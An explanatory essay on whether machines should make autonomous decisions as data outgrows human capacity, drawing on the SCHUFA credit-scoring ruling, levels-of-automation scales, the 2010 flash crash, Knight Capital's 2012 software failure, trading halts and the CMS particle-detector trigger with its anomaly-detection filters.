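# Should machines be allowed to make autonomous decisions as data and complexity outgrow human decision-makers?

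## What does it mean to let a machine decide?

An autonomous decision is a choice that a machine makes and carries out without a person approving that particular choice. Spam filters, credit-scoring software and driverless taxis all make such decisions, most of them unnoticed. Automation is a broader idea. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation agency's design standard, defines it as any device that independently performs a function people used to perform, which includes a dishwasher. To make a decision, a machine must also be able to reach different outcomes on different facts, as a spam filter does when it sends one message to the inbox and another to the junk folder. People delegate when they give a machine the authority to make a whole class of such choices within limits they have set. This practice has spread because many choices now arrive too fast, or with too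 much data, for a person to make each one.

Two cases show how broadly the word "decide" can apply. At the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, a system of hardware and software called the trigger decides in real time which particle collisions to record. Data from the rest is lost within a fraction of a second, and nobody ever looks at it. A collision has no interests to harm, but discarding one could mean missing a discovery.

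The other case concerns a woman in Germany identified in court papers as OQ. A lender refused her a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that scores consumers' creditworthiness. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score, 85.96 according to Verfassungsblog (2023), and described its method in broad terms. It refused to disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them, saying these were trade secrets. According to *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the judgment on her complaint by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), SCHUFA also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the actual decisions.

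### The goal, the rule, the decision and its execution

People can keep each of four things or hand it over to a machine. The goal is what the activity is for. The rule is the standard for reaching a verdict from the facts. The individual decision applies the rule to one case, and execution is the action that follows, such as engaging a brake or sending a rejection letter.

At the collider, physicists choose the goal of catching rare processes and set the rule for which collisions are worth keeping. The trigger applies that rule to each collision and saves or discards the data.

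It is harder to say who decided on OQ's loan. The lender presumably wanted to lend to people who would repay. SCHUFA had the rule for estimating who would, a statistical procedure that places a person in a group with comparable characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as the group has. The lender generally does not have this rule. SCHUFA argued that the lender made the decision, but the German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse consumers whose scores are too low in almost all cases.

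The CJEU concluded that a score with so much influence is itself a decision under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The court worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the scoring company would not have to explain its reasoning to OQ, and the lender could not do so because it had never seen that reasoning.

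*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) draws a general lesson from the ruling. It splits the path to an outcome into prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and argues that when someone adopts a recommendation without exercising judgement, whoever is responsible for the recommendation is also responsible for the decision. This seems right, and it means that the person who signed the refusal will often not be the one who made the decision.

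In ordinary use, an "autonomous" system makes and executes individual decisions under a goal and a rule that people set. In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), a set of interviews for the Future of Life Institute, the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene gives the example of a walking robot. Its operator does not choose where each foot lands, but has decided to be comfortable with the robot choosing. The same article contrasts a map app that chooses the route with a car that chooses the destination. Most people have accepted the map app, but the car would be taking over part of the goal.

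Machine learning makes it less clear who sets the rule. When software learns from past loans which applicants tend to default, people choose the data, the quantity to predict and the cut-off score, but the software calculates the weights. People can still test, change or withdraw the resulting rule. They may be unable to state it, though, which matters a good deal to someone in OQ's position.

### Levels of automation

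Engineers had terms for how much to delegate to a machine long before machine learning was common. According to the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), these began with a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised for operating undersea vehicles remotely. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens reworked the scale into the version that most later writers cite.

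At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers all the options at level 2, a shortlist at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. It carries out its suggestion at level 5 if the person approves, and at level 6 unless the person vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it is programmed to at level 9. At level 10 it acts without reference to the person.

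The more useful contribution of the 2000 paper was to rate autonomy separately for each of four stages of a task, rather than giving the whole machine a single level. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives an example from data analysis, in which a system may carry out a user's chosen action entirely by itself (level 10) but only suggest what the results might mean (level 4).

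Here is where three familiar machines fall on the scale. Its ten descriptions fit choosing and acting best, so a rating of "high" is precise enough for the earlier stages. The placements involve some judgement.

| Machine | Gathering | Analysing | Choosing | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation app | High | High | 3 or 4: shows a few routes and recommends one | 1: the driver steers |
| Spam filter | High | High | 8: sorts without asking, and the user can check the junk folder | 8: moves the message itself |
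| Driverless taxi | High | High | Close to 10 for each manoeuvre, 1 for the destination | Close to 10: the passenger can usually ask it to pull over |

Cars have a separate scale from the engineering body SAE, which *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) summarises as six levels from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). A driverless taxi is at SAE level 4 because it does all the driving inside a defined area and needs nobody ready to take the wheel. The SAE numbers do not match those of the older scale, where level 4 means the machine only makes a suggestion.

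A serious objection to ladders of this kind is that they imply people lose control whenever the machine gains autonomy. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) notes that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejected this trade-off in 2020 and argued for systems that are both highly automated and highly controllable. The collider supports his view. The ladder measures control over individual cases, and physicists have none over individual collisions. But they have a great deal of control over the trigger, because they can rewrite its rule.

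### In, on and over the loop

A second set of terms describes the same arrangements by the person's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect, as when a bank officer signs off on every large loan. With a human on the loop, the machine acts while a person monitors it and can intervene, as when a fraud team watches software block card payments and unblocks some of them. With a human over the loop, people set the goals and limits and review results in aggregate, as physicists do when they study what the trigger has been keeping and adjust it.

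Darapaneni and colleagues describe human approval of every case as the strongest control but also the slowest, and warn that it can become rubber-stamping when cases arrive quickly. Monitoring preserves speed but depends on sustained attention. Review in aggregate works at any volume, but a wrong done to one person is discovered late, if at all. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend combining the three according to the stakes. For example, a person could approve loans above a certain value while software handles the rest under supervision.

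The phrases mislead unless the speaker says which loop they mean. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to the ethics of military AI, points out that the meaning of "in the loop" depends on how narrowly or broadly the speaker draws the loop, which many speakers never specify. A taxi passenger, for example, is in the loop for the journey as a whole but not for each lane change. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by specifying what the overseer can change. A radiologist who corrects an error in one patient's AI-written report exercises real-time oversight. A designer who notices the software's accuracy drifting over many patients and retrains it exercises systemic oversight. Compliance officers are a further layer, with the power to enforce regulations and contracts.

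OQ's case shows why the label alone settles little. If a bank employee had personally approved every refusal, but turned down nearly everyone with a low score, having a person in the loop would have added little more than a signature.

### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

When a machine makes a bad decision, asking who is responsible can mean three different things, and a case from Hamburg shows the difference. In September 2025 the city's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) announced a fine of €492,000 against a financial company whose software had refused several customers' credit card applications despite their good credit standing (*Zwischenbilanz 2025*, 2025). The law firm Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000* (2025) adds that no human oversaw the decisions and that customers who asked for the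 reasons did not get a sufficient explanation.

Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision, answer for it and face the consequences. The Hamburg company still had that duty after it handed the decisions to software. In the regulator's view, it failed to explain those decisions properly. EU law permits automated refusals where they are necessary for a contract, where legislation authorises them or where the customer has explicitly consented, subject to safeguards.

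Liability means being legally required to pay for harm or face punishment for it. Here, the liability was the fine. A customer who lost money because of a refusal would need to bring a separate claim.

Moral responsibility is about blame, which the fine does not settle. If a manager knew that the software was turning away sound applicants and let it run, it is easy to blame the manager. But if the staff had tested the software honestly and it failed in a way none of them could have foreseen, no individual would seem to deserve blame, though the company would still owe its customers an explanation and might owe them money. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which, some argue, no person can fairly be blamed because a machine made the choice. Whether such gaps exist is disputed, but a company can still be accountable and liable even when no one is to blame.

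### What the two sides dispute

Those who favour delegation point to the harm of refusing it. If a person had to approve every collision, the collider would record next to nothing, and any knowledge in the missing data would be lost. If a car had to wait for permission to brake, people would die. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, told Conn that people are too slow for algorithmic trading and cannot hold thousands of variables in mind. He said that AI already made over 85% of stock trades, a figure that must include a lot of fairly simple automated trading. The argument for delegation gets stronger if machines also err less often than people, since leaving decisions to people then leads to avoidable mistakes. Whether machines do err less often is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on the kind of decision.

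Opponents worry that no person will be able to answer for the result. A loan officer may be as wrong as any software, but an applicant can ask the officer for reasons, argue back and complain to a manager. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, warned that without human control it may be unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong. Adding human oversight does not necessarily solve this problem. Gaube and colleagues caution that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it, and so create an illusion of control.

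Neither camp takes an all-or-nothing position. One of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2017, says that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", in pursuit of objectives that humans have chosen. This principle allows delegation as long as it is deliberate. The researchers whom Conn interviewed about it differed on how much control people should keep. John Havens, who directed an ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, was among the strictest. He wanted people kept in the loop until there was evidence that leaving them out did more good than harm, a condition that a machine might meet. Lin thought the need for meaningful human control depended on the decision. Yampolskiy was the most relaxed about machines deciding, but he still wanted people to be able to step in wherever a machine's choice differed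 from the one they would have made with enough time and data. He called finding those cases an unsolved problem.

Greene liked the spirit of the principle but doubted that it would stay easy to follow. Deliberately delegating a robot's footsteps is simple enough. But an employer who tells someone to fix a problem assumes, without saying so, that they won't commit murder or spend the company's whole budget to do it. If a machine is flexible enough to take such instructions, Greene asked, "how do you delegate anything without delegating everything?" Someone who gives an open-ended order hands over much of the rule along with the decision, perhaps without noticing.

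## When do data and complexity become too much for people?

People who want machines to take over a decision usually start from human limits. There are too many card payments for staff to check, for example, or too little time for a driver to brake. In full, the argument runs like this:

1. In some activities people cannot properly decide every case, because there are too many cases, too little time or too many interacting factors.
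2. Every one of those cases still needs its own decision, at the pace at which it arrives.
3. A machine can make those decisions well enough.
4. No other objection, such as the loss of anyone to hold to account, is strong enough to rule the machine out.
5. So a machine should make them.

People can handle only so much data and complexity, but "too much for people" covers three problems with different remedies. Even where people reach their limits, it remains an open question whether machines decide well enough and whether anyone can answer for the results. The weakest step in the argument for machine autonomy is the assumption, rarely stated, that every case needs its own decision as soon as it arrives.

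### Too many cases

Visa reported that it processed about 234 billion transactions in its 2024 financial year, or roughly 7,400 per second. Suppose that a person had to approve each one and took 30 seconds over it. Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, gives the average number of people who would be working at any moment:

reviewers busy = cases per second × seconds per case

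That makes 7,400 × 30 = 222,000 people at work at any moment, day and night. Someone on a 40-hour week covers less than a quarter of the week's 168 hours, so the network would need more than 900,000 employees. At $20 an hour, their pay would be about $39 billion a year, more than Visa's revenue of about $36 billion that year.

The law holds for long-run averages in any system that clears cases as fast as they arrive, even if they arrive irregularly. With fewer than 222,000 people at work, the queue would keep growing. Because this figure is an average, the network would need extra staff for the Christmas rush.

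So volume is mainly a problem of cost, which an organisation can reduce. If software settled all but one payment in a thousand, 222 people working at once could review the rest. Hiring more people would not shorten the delay, though. A customer at a till expects an answer within a few seconds, and each of the 222,000 reviewers needed to check every payment would still take 30 seconds.

### Too many interacting factors

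Extra staff may not help either when a single case is itself too complex. The American economist and political scientist Herbert Simon argued in 1955 that people lack the knowledge and calculating ability to compare the consequences of every option and pick the best, as economists then assumed they did. He later called this bounded rationality. Twenty yes-or-no factors make more than a million combinations (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), so a doctor weighing 20 symptoms and risk factors cannot have thought about each combination separately. According to Simon, people search only until they find an option that is good enough. Someone selling a house, for example, takes the first offer above a certain price, and lowers that price if no offers come.

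Bounded rationality applies to computers as well as people. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), made this point about checkers programs in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He noted that neither people nor programs could work through every possible reply to every move, so both relied on rough estimates of how good a position was. A computer can consider far more combinations than a person can, but on very hard problems it also has to accept a solution that is good enough.

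W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and another pioneer of cybernetics, described a stricter limit in 1956. His law of requisite variety concerns anyone or anything that tries to keep an outcome steady against disturbances, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room:

H(outcomes) ≥ H(disturbances) − H(responses)

H stands for entropy, which measures variety in bits. If all possibilities are equally likely, the number of bits is the number of times one must halve the list to reach a single item. A list of 1,024 possibilities has 10 bits and a list of four has 2.

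Suppose that trading software can meet 1,024 equally likely market conditions, and its supervisor can choose among four settings. Under any one setting, no two conditions lead to the same outcome, so with four settings, at most four conditions can share an outcome. That leaves at least 1,024 ÷ 4 = 256 possible outcomes. In bits, the conditions have 10 bits of variation and the settings can remove at most 2, so at least 8 remain. To get the same outcome every time, the supervisor would need 1,024 settings and would have to know which condition had arisen.

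This result assumes that under any one setting, different conditions lead to different outcomes. An off switch doesn't fit that assumption, because it stops trading whatever the market is doing. Under the law, harmless outcomes also count as much as harmful ones, so the supervisor may have enough control if 250 of the 256 are harmless. The extra responses can come from people instead of a machine, since a team of specialists has more of them than one generalist. A firm can also reduce the disturbances it faces by selling simpler products.

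### Too little time

Wiener's larger worry was speed. His article in *Science* on 6 May 1960 started from the claim that machines do some tasks much faster than people, even when the machines are no more intelligent. People may therefore not understand what a machine has done until long after it has finished, when their criticism is of no use. An off switch does not solve this, because someone must know when to use it. He compared the problem to ataxia, a condition in which patients with healthy muscles cannot stand because they do not feel where their limbs are.

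Machines that learn worried him even more. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, checkers programs could beat the people who had written them, using tactics those people might not have foreseen. He wrote that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they "had better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they want.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the best-known checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* that September. In the passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and, apart from the occasional malfunction, produces only what people have put into it. He argued that any intentions it appears to have are the programmer's, or are derived from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified.

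Samuel also advocated delegation. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) wrote of problems that "should, in all justice, be delegated to machines" but still seemed to need human intelligence. Samuel (1981) had not softened his position when he drafted comments on one of Wiener's earlier, more optimistic papers. He complained of Wiener's later "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged those fears largely unjustified.

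The argument about speed holds even if machines have no will of their own. Samuel's refutation is a good reply to anyone who expects them to develop one, and Wiener invited it by writing about slaves who come to dominate their masters. But Wiener also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory does only what its owner programmed it to do. A fast machine can repeat people's mistakes thousands of times before they notice. Samuel mentioned malfunctions only as a rare exception, but a single malfunction may be enough to cause serious harm.

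### What human limits leave open

When people cannot decide every case, there are alternatives to letting a machine decide. Tax authorities audit only a sample of returns. Air traffic controllers who have too many aircraft to handle can hold flights on the ground until traffic eases. A lender can replace a complicated test of creditworthiness with a short one that staff can apply and explain. Some tasks are also optional. For example, a shop that cannot check whether thousands of personalised prices are fair can charge everyone the same.

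These alternatives do not always work. Random sampling would be of little use at the Large Hadron Collider, where up to a billion collisions happen each second and the ones physicists most want are extremely rare. A driver cannot ask for more time when a child runs into the road. Driving more slowly would have helped, but even a slower driver may have only a second or so to decide to brake.

The case for letting a machine decide is therefore strongest when physical events require a fast decision and delay does harm. It is much weaker when the time pressure comes from other machines, because people can agree to slow those down. Much of the pressure in financial markets comes from other machines, and two failures there show what can happen.

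### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Fifty years to the day after Wiener's article appeared, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor had started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly the contracts sold.

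High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and began trading them with one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading added to the volume, so the program sold faster, even though few buyers were keeping the contracts.

In the speech *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, Berman (2010), an adviser at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described how orders to buy E-mini contracts fell away. Standing buy orders covered about 100,000 contracts that morning, 15,000 by 2:40 p.m., and only about 1,000 roughly four minutes later. The price of the E-mini fell by more than 5%.

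At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), said the pause gave traders time to enter new orders, and that this led to the recovery. The E-mini did start rising at about that time. But the prices of hundreds of individual shares and funds then plunged, some to a penny or less, and Procter & Gamble was briefly down 36%.

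Many firms had by then stopped trading shares. They told investigators that they had hit their internal risk limits, or could not tell whether prices were real or a data fault. These firms were able to stop trading but, much like Wiener's patients with ataxia, had no sense of what was happening. Investigators needed three months just to assemble and analyse the data on share trading. *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, a page from the CFTC, the futures regulator that worked with the SEC, dates their final report to 30 September, almost five months after the crash.

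It is still unclear how far the one large sale was to blame. Roughly half of the 75,000 contracts were sold after 2:45, while the price was recovering. In 2016 a British trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, pleaded guilty to US charges of wire fraud and of placing orders he meant to cancel, a practice that prosecutors said had contributed to the crash. Berman rejected both the claim that high-frequency traders had directly caused the crash and the claim that they had steadied prices. The investigators concluded that automated selling programs and trading algorithms can together "quickly erode liquidity", the supply of willing buyers and sellers (reprinted in the blog Misunderstood Finance, 2010). A person watching the market that afternoon was certainly too slow to keep up, but much of the speed came from programs reacting to one another.

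### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The flash crash involved many firms' software, but two years later one firm created an overload by itself. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million because of a fault in the software that sent its orders to exchanges.

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the trouble began when a technician copied new code to seven of the firm's servers but missed the eighth. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 programmers had moved the part that stopped Power Peg by counting completed trades, and nobody had tested the function since. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so when customers' orders with that setting reached the eighth server, the server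 sent orders to the market without stopping.

Over 45 minutes the software turned these 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of others it had sold without owning. The loss averaged roughly $10 million for every minute the fault lasted.

Senior staff saw the positions growing soon after the market opened. Their monitoring tool did not display the firm's limits, raised no automatic alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account accumulating the positions had a limit of $2 million, but that limit was not connected to the software sending the orders. Staff tried to find the fault while trading continued. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, which activated Power Peg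 on those as well.

Knight fits Wiener's view better than Samuel's, because the staff could have disconnected the system at any time but did not understand soon enough that they should. Samuel was still right in one sense, since the system did only what people had programmed it to do, although they had done so years earlier and forgotten about it.

The Knight case is also weak evidence that overload forces people to delegate. By Little's law, five people spending one minute on each order could have handled 212 orders in 45 minutes. Knight handled far more orders than that on a normal day and did need automation, but its own software produced the 4 million trades that nobody could follow.

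People had their best chances to prevent the loss earlier, when there was plenty of time. The SEC found that a second person checking the installation could have caught the missing server. An internal system also sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error before the market opened at 9:30, the first at about 8:01. The emails were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) announced as its first case under a 2010 market access rule. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond preset financial limits before they reach an exchange.

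### Trading halts

Regulators also responded to the flash crash by slowing the market down. Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the futures regulator, asked for "deep breath mechanisms" that would briefly halt trading when prices became too volatile (Chilton, in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*).

In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial in which exchanges paused trading in any S&P 500 share whose price moved by at least 10% within five minutes. In September it extended the trial to shares in the Russell 1000 index and some funds. About a dozen shares had triggered a pause by mid-October, and Berman called the trial a success. He said the industry broadly agreed on an improvement, which exchanges began to introduce in 2013. It prevents trades outside a moving price band, set at 5% either side of the recent average price for most large companies.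 Trading pauses for five minutes only if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds.

So the pace of the market was partly a choice, and people could change it. They wrote a rule for when trading should stop, rather than going back to approving trades themselves, and left software to apply it because a person would have been too slow to call a five-second pause at 2:45:28. A halt also avoids the difficulty Ashby identified, since it works without anyone diagnosing which of a thousand things has gone wrong.

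Trading halts can also cause harm. On 24 August 2015, after steep falls in Asian markets, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds, but they struggled to do so while many of those shares and funds were halted. Some funds' prices fell far below the value of their holdings, and investors who sold that morning lost money needlessly. The exchanges later changed how trading restarts after a halt to make repeated pauses less likely.

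## How does the Large Hadron Collider decide which data to discard?

Physicists would gain nothing by pausing the Large Hadron Collider the way exchanges pause trading to let people catch up, because the processes they are looking for are so rare that they need as many collisions as they can get. Bunches of protons cross up to 40 million times a second inside CMS, one of the collider's two general-purpose detectors. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) puts the raw data at about 40 terabytes a second. Storing it all would take about 3.5 million terabytes a day, so the detector's filtering system, called the trigger, has to keep only a tiny fraction.

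### One event's path through the trigger

Bunches of protons meet every 25 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), and dozens of pairs may collide in a single crossing. Physicists call the data from one crossing an event, and the trigger keeps or discards the whole event rather than individual collisions.

Suppose an event contains a muon, a heavier relative of the electron, flying out sideways at high energy. Muons like this often come from the decay of much heavier particles, so physicists usually want to keep the event. The detector's readings stay in short-term memory while a coarse summary goes to the first level of the trigger. The summary covers only the calorimeters, which measure energy, and the muon chambers. The first level runs on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure for a particular calculation. It has about 4 microseconds (millionths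 of a second) to accept or reject the event. Another 160 crossings can happen in that time, so the memory has to hold their readings too.

The chips compare the summary with a list of rules. One rule from 2018 accepts any event with a muon above 22 GeV (a unit of energy). If an event satisfies at least one rule, CMS reads out its complete data. Otherwise, newer readings soon overwrite the data, and nobody can recover it, as Vami (2026) points out in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*.

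Up to 100,000 events a second go on to the second stage, the high-level trigger. Software on a large bank of computers takes a few hundred milliseconds to reconstruct each event in more detail, including the tracks of individual particles. According to the collaboration's *Performance of the CMS Level-1 trigger in proton-proton collisions* (2020), the software keeps about one event in 100, or roughly 1,000 a second, for permanent storage.

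### How much the trigger discards

Published figures for the share of data discarded differ, mainly because they measure different things. Abhijith Gandrakota, a CMS physicist at the US laboratory Fermilab, gives 99.75% in the slides *Realtime Anomaly Detection @ L1 Trigger* (2024). That figure covers only the first level of filtering, which passes 100,000 out of 40 million events, or 0.25%.

About one event in 20,000 survives both stages, according to Traczyk's *Smarter decisions at the speed of collisions*, an article for CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider. That means 2,000 events are stored each second and 99.995% are discarded. If 1,000 were stored each second, as in the 2020 paper, one in 40,000 would survive.

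The highest figure, 99.999%, comes from ATLAS's *Your phone is smarter than the world's biggest particle detectors* (2026), an essay by David Miller, a physicist at the University of Chicago. It would mean storing one event in 100,000, or 400 a second. *The CMS trigger system* (2016) reports that average rate for CMS during the collider's first run, from 2009 to 2013. For today's detectors, the 99.999% figure is probably just rounded to a power of ten, since Miller also gave the reduction as 10⁻⁵ in the 2021 slides *Towards an Interpretable Data-driven Trigger System for High-Throughput Physics Facilities*.

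The figure of 40 million crossings a second is a maximum. In 2018, typically 2,544 of the 3,564 possible positions in the beam held bunches that collided at CMS, so the actual rate was just under 29 million. For some events, CMS discards the full data and keeps only a short summary of what the trigger reconstructed, a practice physicists call scouting.

### Who writes the rules

The list of first-level rules, which physicists call the menu, held between 350 and 400 rules by the end of 2018. About 250 of these collected only a sample of the events that satisfied them, for calibration and similar tasks. About 100 more were stricter versions held in reserve, and the remaining 50 or so supplied the data for the main physics analyses. *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026) reports 141 purpose-built rules at the first level, a figure that probably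 excludes the sampled rules.

Together, the rules can accept up to 100,000 events a second. A lower muon threshold would catch more decays of some known particles, but it would use capacity that another group wants for its dark matter search. In a typical menu, rules that look for one or two objects of a single type, such as two muons, took up about three-quarters of the capacity. Physicists test a proposed menu on simulated or previously recorded events and adjust the thresholds until the total is within the limit. They can also "prescale" a rule by N, which means accepting only one in every N events that satisfy it. As the beam weakens over several hours, CMS switches to smaller prescales to use the freed capacity.

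Software can also help divide the bandwidth. In 2024 LHCb, a smaller experiment at the collider, used a program to find thresholds that would give each analysis group a fair share, after physicists had decided what counted as fair. *An Automated Bandwidth Division for the LHCb Upgrade Trigger* (2025) describes the program's aim as minimising the overall gap between the largest share of wanted events each group could catch and the share it actually gets.

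### Filters that learn what is ordinary

A trigger menu can only select the kinds of collisions its designers thought to include. Symmetry's *LHC physicists can't save them all* quotes Javier Duarte, a CMS physicist at the University of California, San Diego, on the fear that physicists had missed new physics because they "designed the triggers with certain ideas in mind".

Machine learning offers a way to catch unexpected phenomena, but it can also miss them. When Mike Williams, now at MIT, proposed using it in LHCb's trigger in 2010, many experts worried about how an algorithm would treat a particle unlike any in its training data. For example, it might reject a new particle for living too long. Williams built in a fixed rule that a long lifetime always counts as interesting, even if it is longer than any in the training data. LHCb has used versions of this algorithm ever since.

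In 2024 CMS began using two algorithms, AXOL1TL and CICADA, that look for unusual events rather than any particular particle. Both derive from the autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. An encoder compresses an event into a few numbers, and a decoder tries to rebuild the event from them. Training on ordinary events reduces the difference between each event and its rebuilt version. The networks tend to rebuild unusual events less accurately, so the size of the error can serve as an anomaly score.

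AXOL1TL works on objects that the first level has already identified: up to ten jets (sprays of particles), four electrons or photons, four muons and a measure of missing energy. It uses a variational autoencoder, whose encoder produces a mean μ and a spread σ for each of eight quantities instead of eight exact values. Each pair describes a bell curve. Training penalises curves that differ from a standard one with mean 0 and spread 1, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

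D_KL = ½ Σ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ²)

This is zero when every curve matches the standard one, and it grows as they move apart. Running the decoder on every event would take too much time and space on the chip, so the designers left it out and kept only the squared means:

score = μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μ₈²

If all eight means are 0.5, the score is 8 × 0.25 = 2. If two of them are 3 instead, it rises to 19.5. The penalty keeps the means of ordinary events fairly close to zero, so a high score suggests an unusual event. According to Giacalone (2026), in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*, the fifth version, from 2025, uses reconstruction error to score events instead of this shortcut. At the same overall rate, it catches more events from most of the simulated signals that CMS uses as tests.

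CICADA starts earlier in the chain, with the energy in 252 regions of the calorimeter arranged as an 18 × 14 image. Its autoencoder was too big for the chips, so the designers used distillation. They recorded the full autoencoder's scores for many events, then used this "teacher" to train a much smaller "student" network to predict the score from the image without reconstructing it.

The two algorithms take 50 to 80 nanoseconds to process each event. A new event can arrive every 25 nanoseconds, so the chips start on the next one before finishing the last.

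### What the new filters kept

The CMS team first ran AXOL1TL on a copy of the hardware that makes the final first-level decision. The copy received the same live data but could not cause CMS to record anything, according to Gandrakota's *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (2024). The conference abstract *Realtime Anomaly Detection in the CMS Experiment* (2024) reports that CMS added AXOL1TL to the real trigger menu in May 2024.

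The two algorithms selected more than four billion events that year. Almost 740 million of these satisfied no other first-level rule, so CMS would otherwise have lost them. AXOL1TL accounts for nearly all of both totals, since CICADA collected data for only a small part of the year. Counts from CMS show how AXOL1TL's results depended on how high a score it required:

| AXOL1TL threshold | Events selected | Satisfied no other rule | Share |
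|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 4.22 billion | 738 million | 17.5% |
| Tight | 2.62 billion | 318 million | 12.2% |
| Very tight | 0.95 billion | 48 million | 5.0% |

The rows overlap because an event above the strictest threshold is also above the others. Conventional rules would have kept 95% of the highest-scoring events anyway. This fits a bias acknowledged in the CMS study, where high scores tend to go to busy events, with many particles and a lot of energy. Conventional rules already catch most of these. The new filters add more among events whose energy falls just below the conventional thresholds.

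Four billion events is also less data than it sounds. Gandrakota reported that CMS stored events from the middle threshold with minimal information and sent those from the strictest threshold for full reconstruction. Vami puts the events that only the new filters selected at less than 1% of the first level's total rate.

Some evidence suggests that the scores reflect more than noise. When physicists plotted the masses of muon pairs in AXOL1TL's events, they found clear peaks for two known particles, the J/ψ and the Z boson, although the training had used no information about either. The rarer Z boson stood out more. However, this does not establish that the method would find a new particle.

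CMS's filter for unexpected collisions has not yet led to a discovery. CMS still has to search the new data, and *Anomaly Detection in the CMS Level 1 Trigger*, a conference abstract by Bruhwiler, lists that search as a planned paper. Physicists have already used five related techniques on stored data from 2016 to 2018 and found nothing above 3 standard deviations, while a discovery usually requires 5. In tests with simulated signals, all five techniques beat a general search but did worse than a search designed for the specific signal, so a filter for the unexpected works better as a supplement to the trigger menu than as a replacement for it.

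Scores also drift when the number of collisions per crossing changes or the detector ages. According to the CMS study, the models need continuous monitoring and periodic retraining. The study attributes the safe deployment to thresholds that controlled the rate of selected events, so a malfunctioning filter could not swamp the system. ATLAS has been more cautious with its own anomaly trigger, GELATO. Giacalone reports that GELATO was passing one event per second at the first level, against a target of 500.

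### Checking a filter when its rejects are gone

If the trigger discards something important, the evidence of the mistake is lost too. Physicists work around this with a "zero-bias" trigger, which records a small random sample of events, requiring only that two bunches crossed. The sample includes events that every other rule would reject, much as a random tax audit includes returns that look normal. Physicists use the sample to estimate how many events a new rule would accept, and they trained AXOL1TL and CICADA on it.

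Random samples are much less useful for studying rare events. One 2016 run at CMS collected 1.99 million randomly selected, or "zero-bias", events in about 16.5 hours, which is about 34 a second out of a possible 40 million. A busy beam produces roughly one Higgs boson a second at CMS, so at that sampling rate one would appear in the data about once in two weeks of continuous running. A new particle might be thousands of times rarer. Physicists can therefore use zero-bias data to check that a filter treats ordinary events as intended, but not to work out how many discoveries it has discarded.

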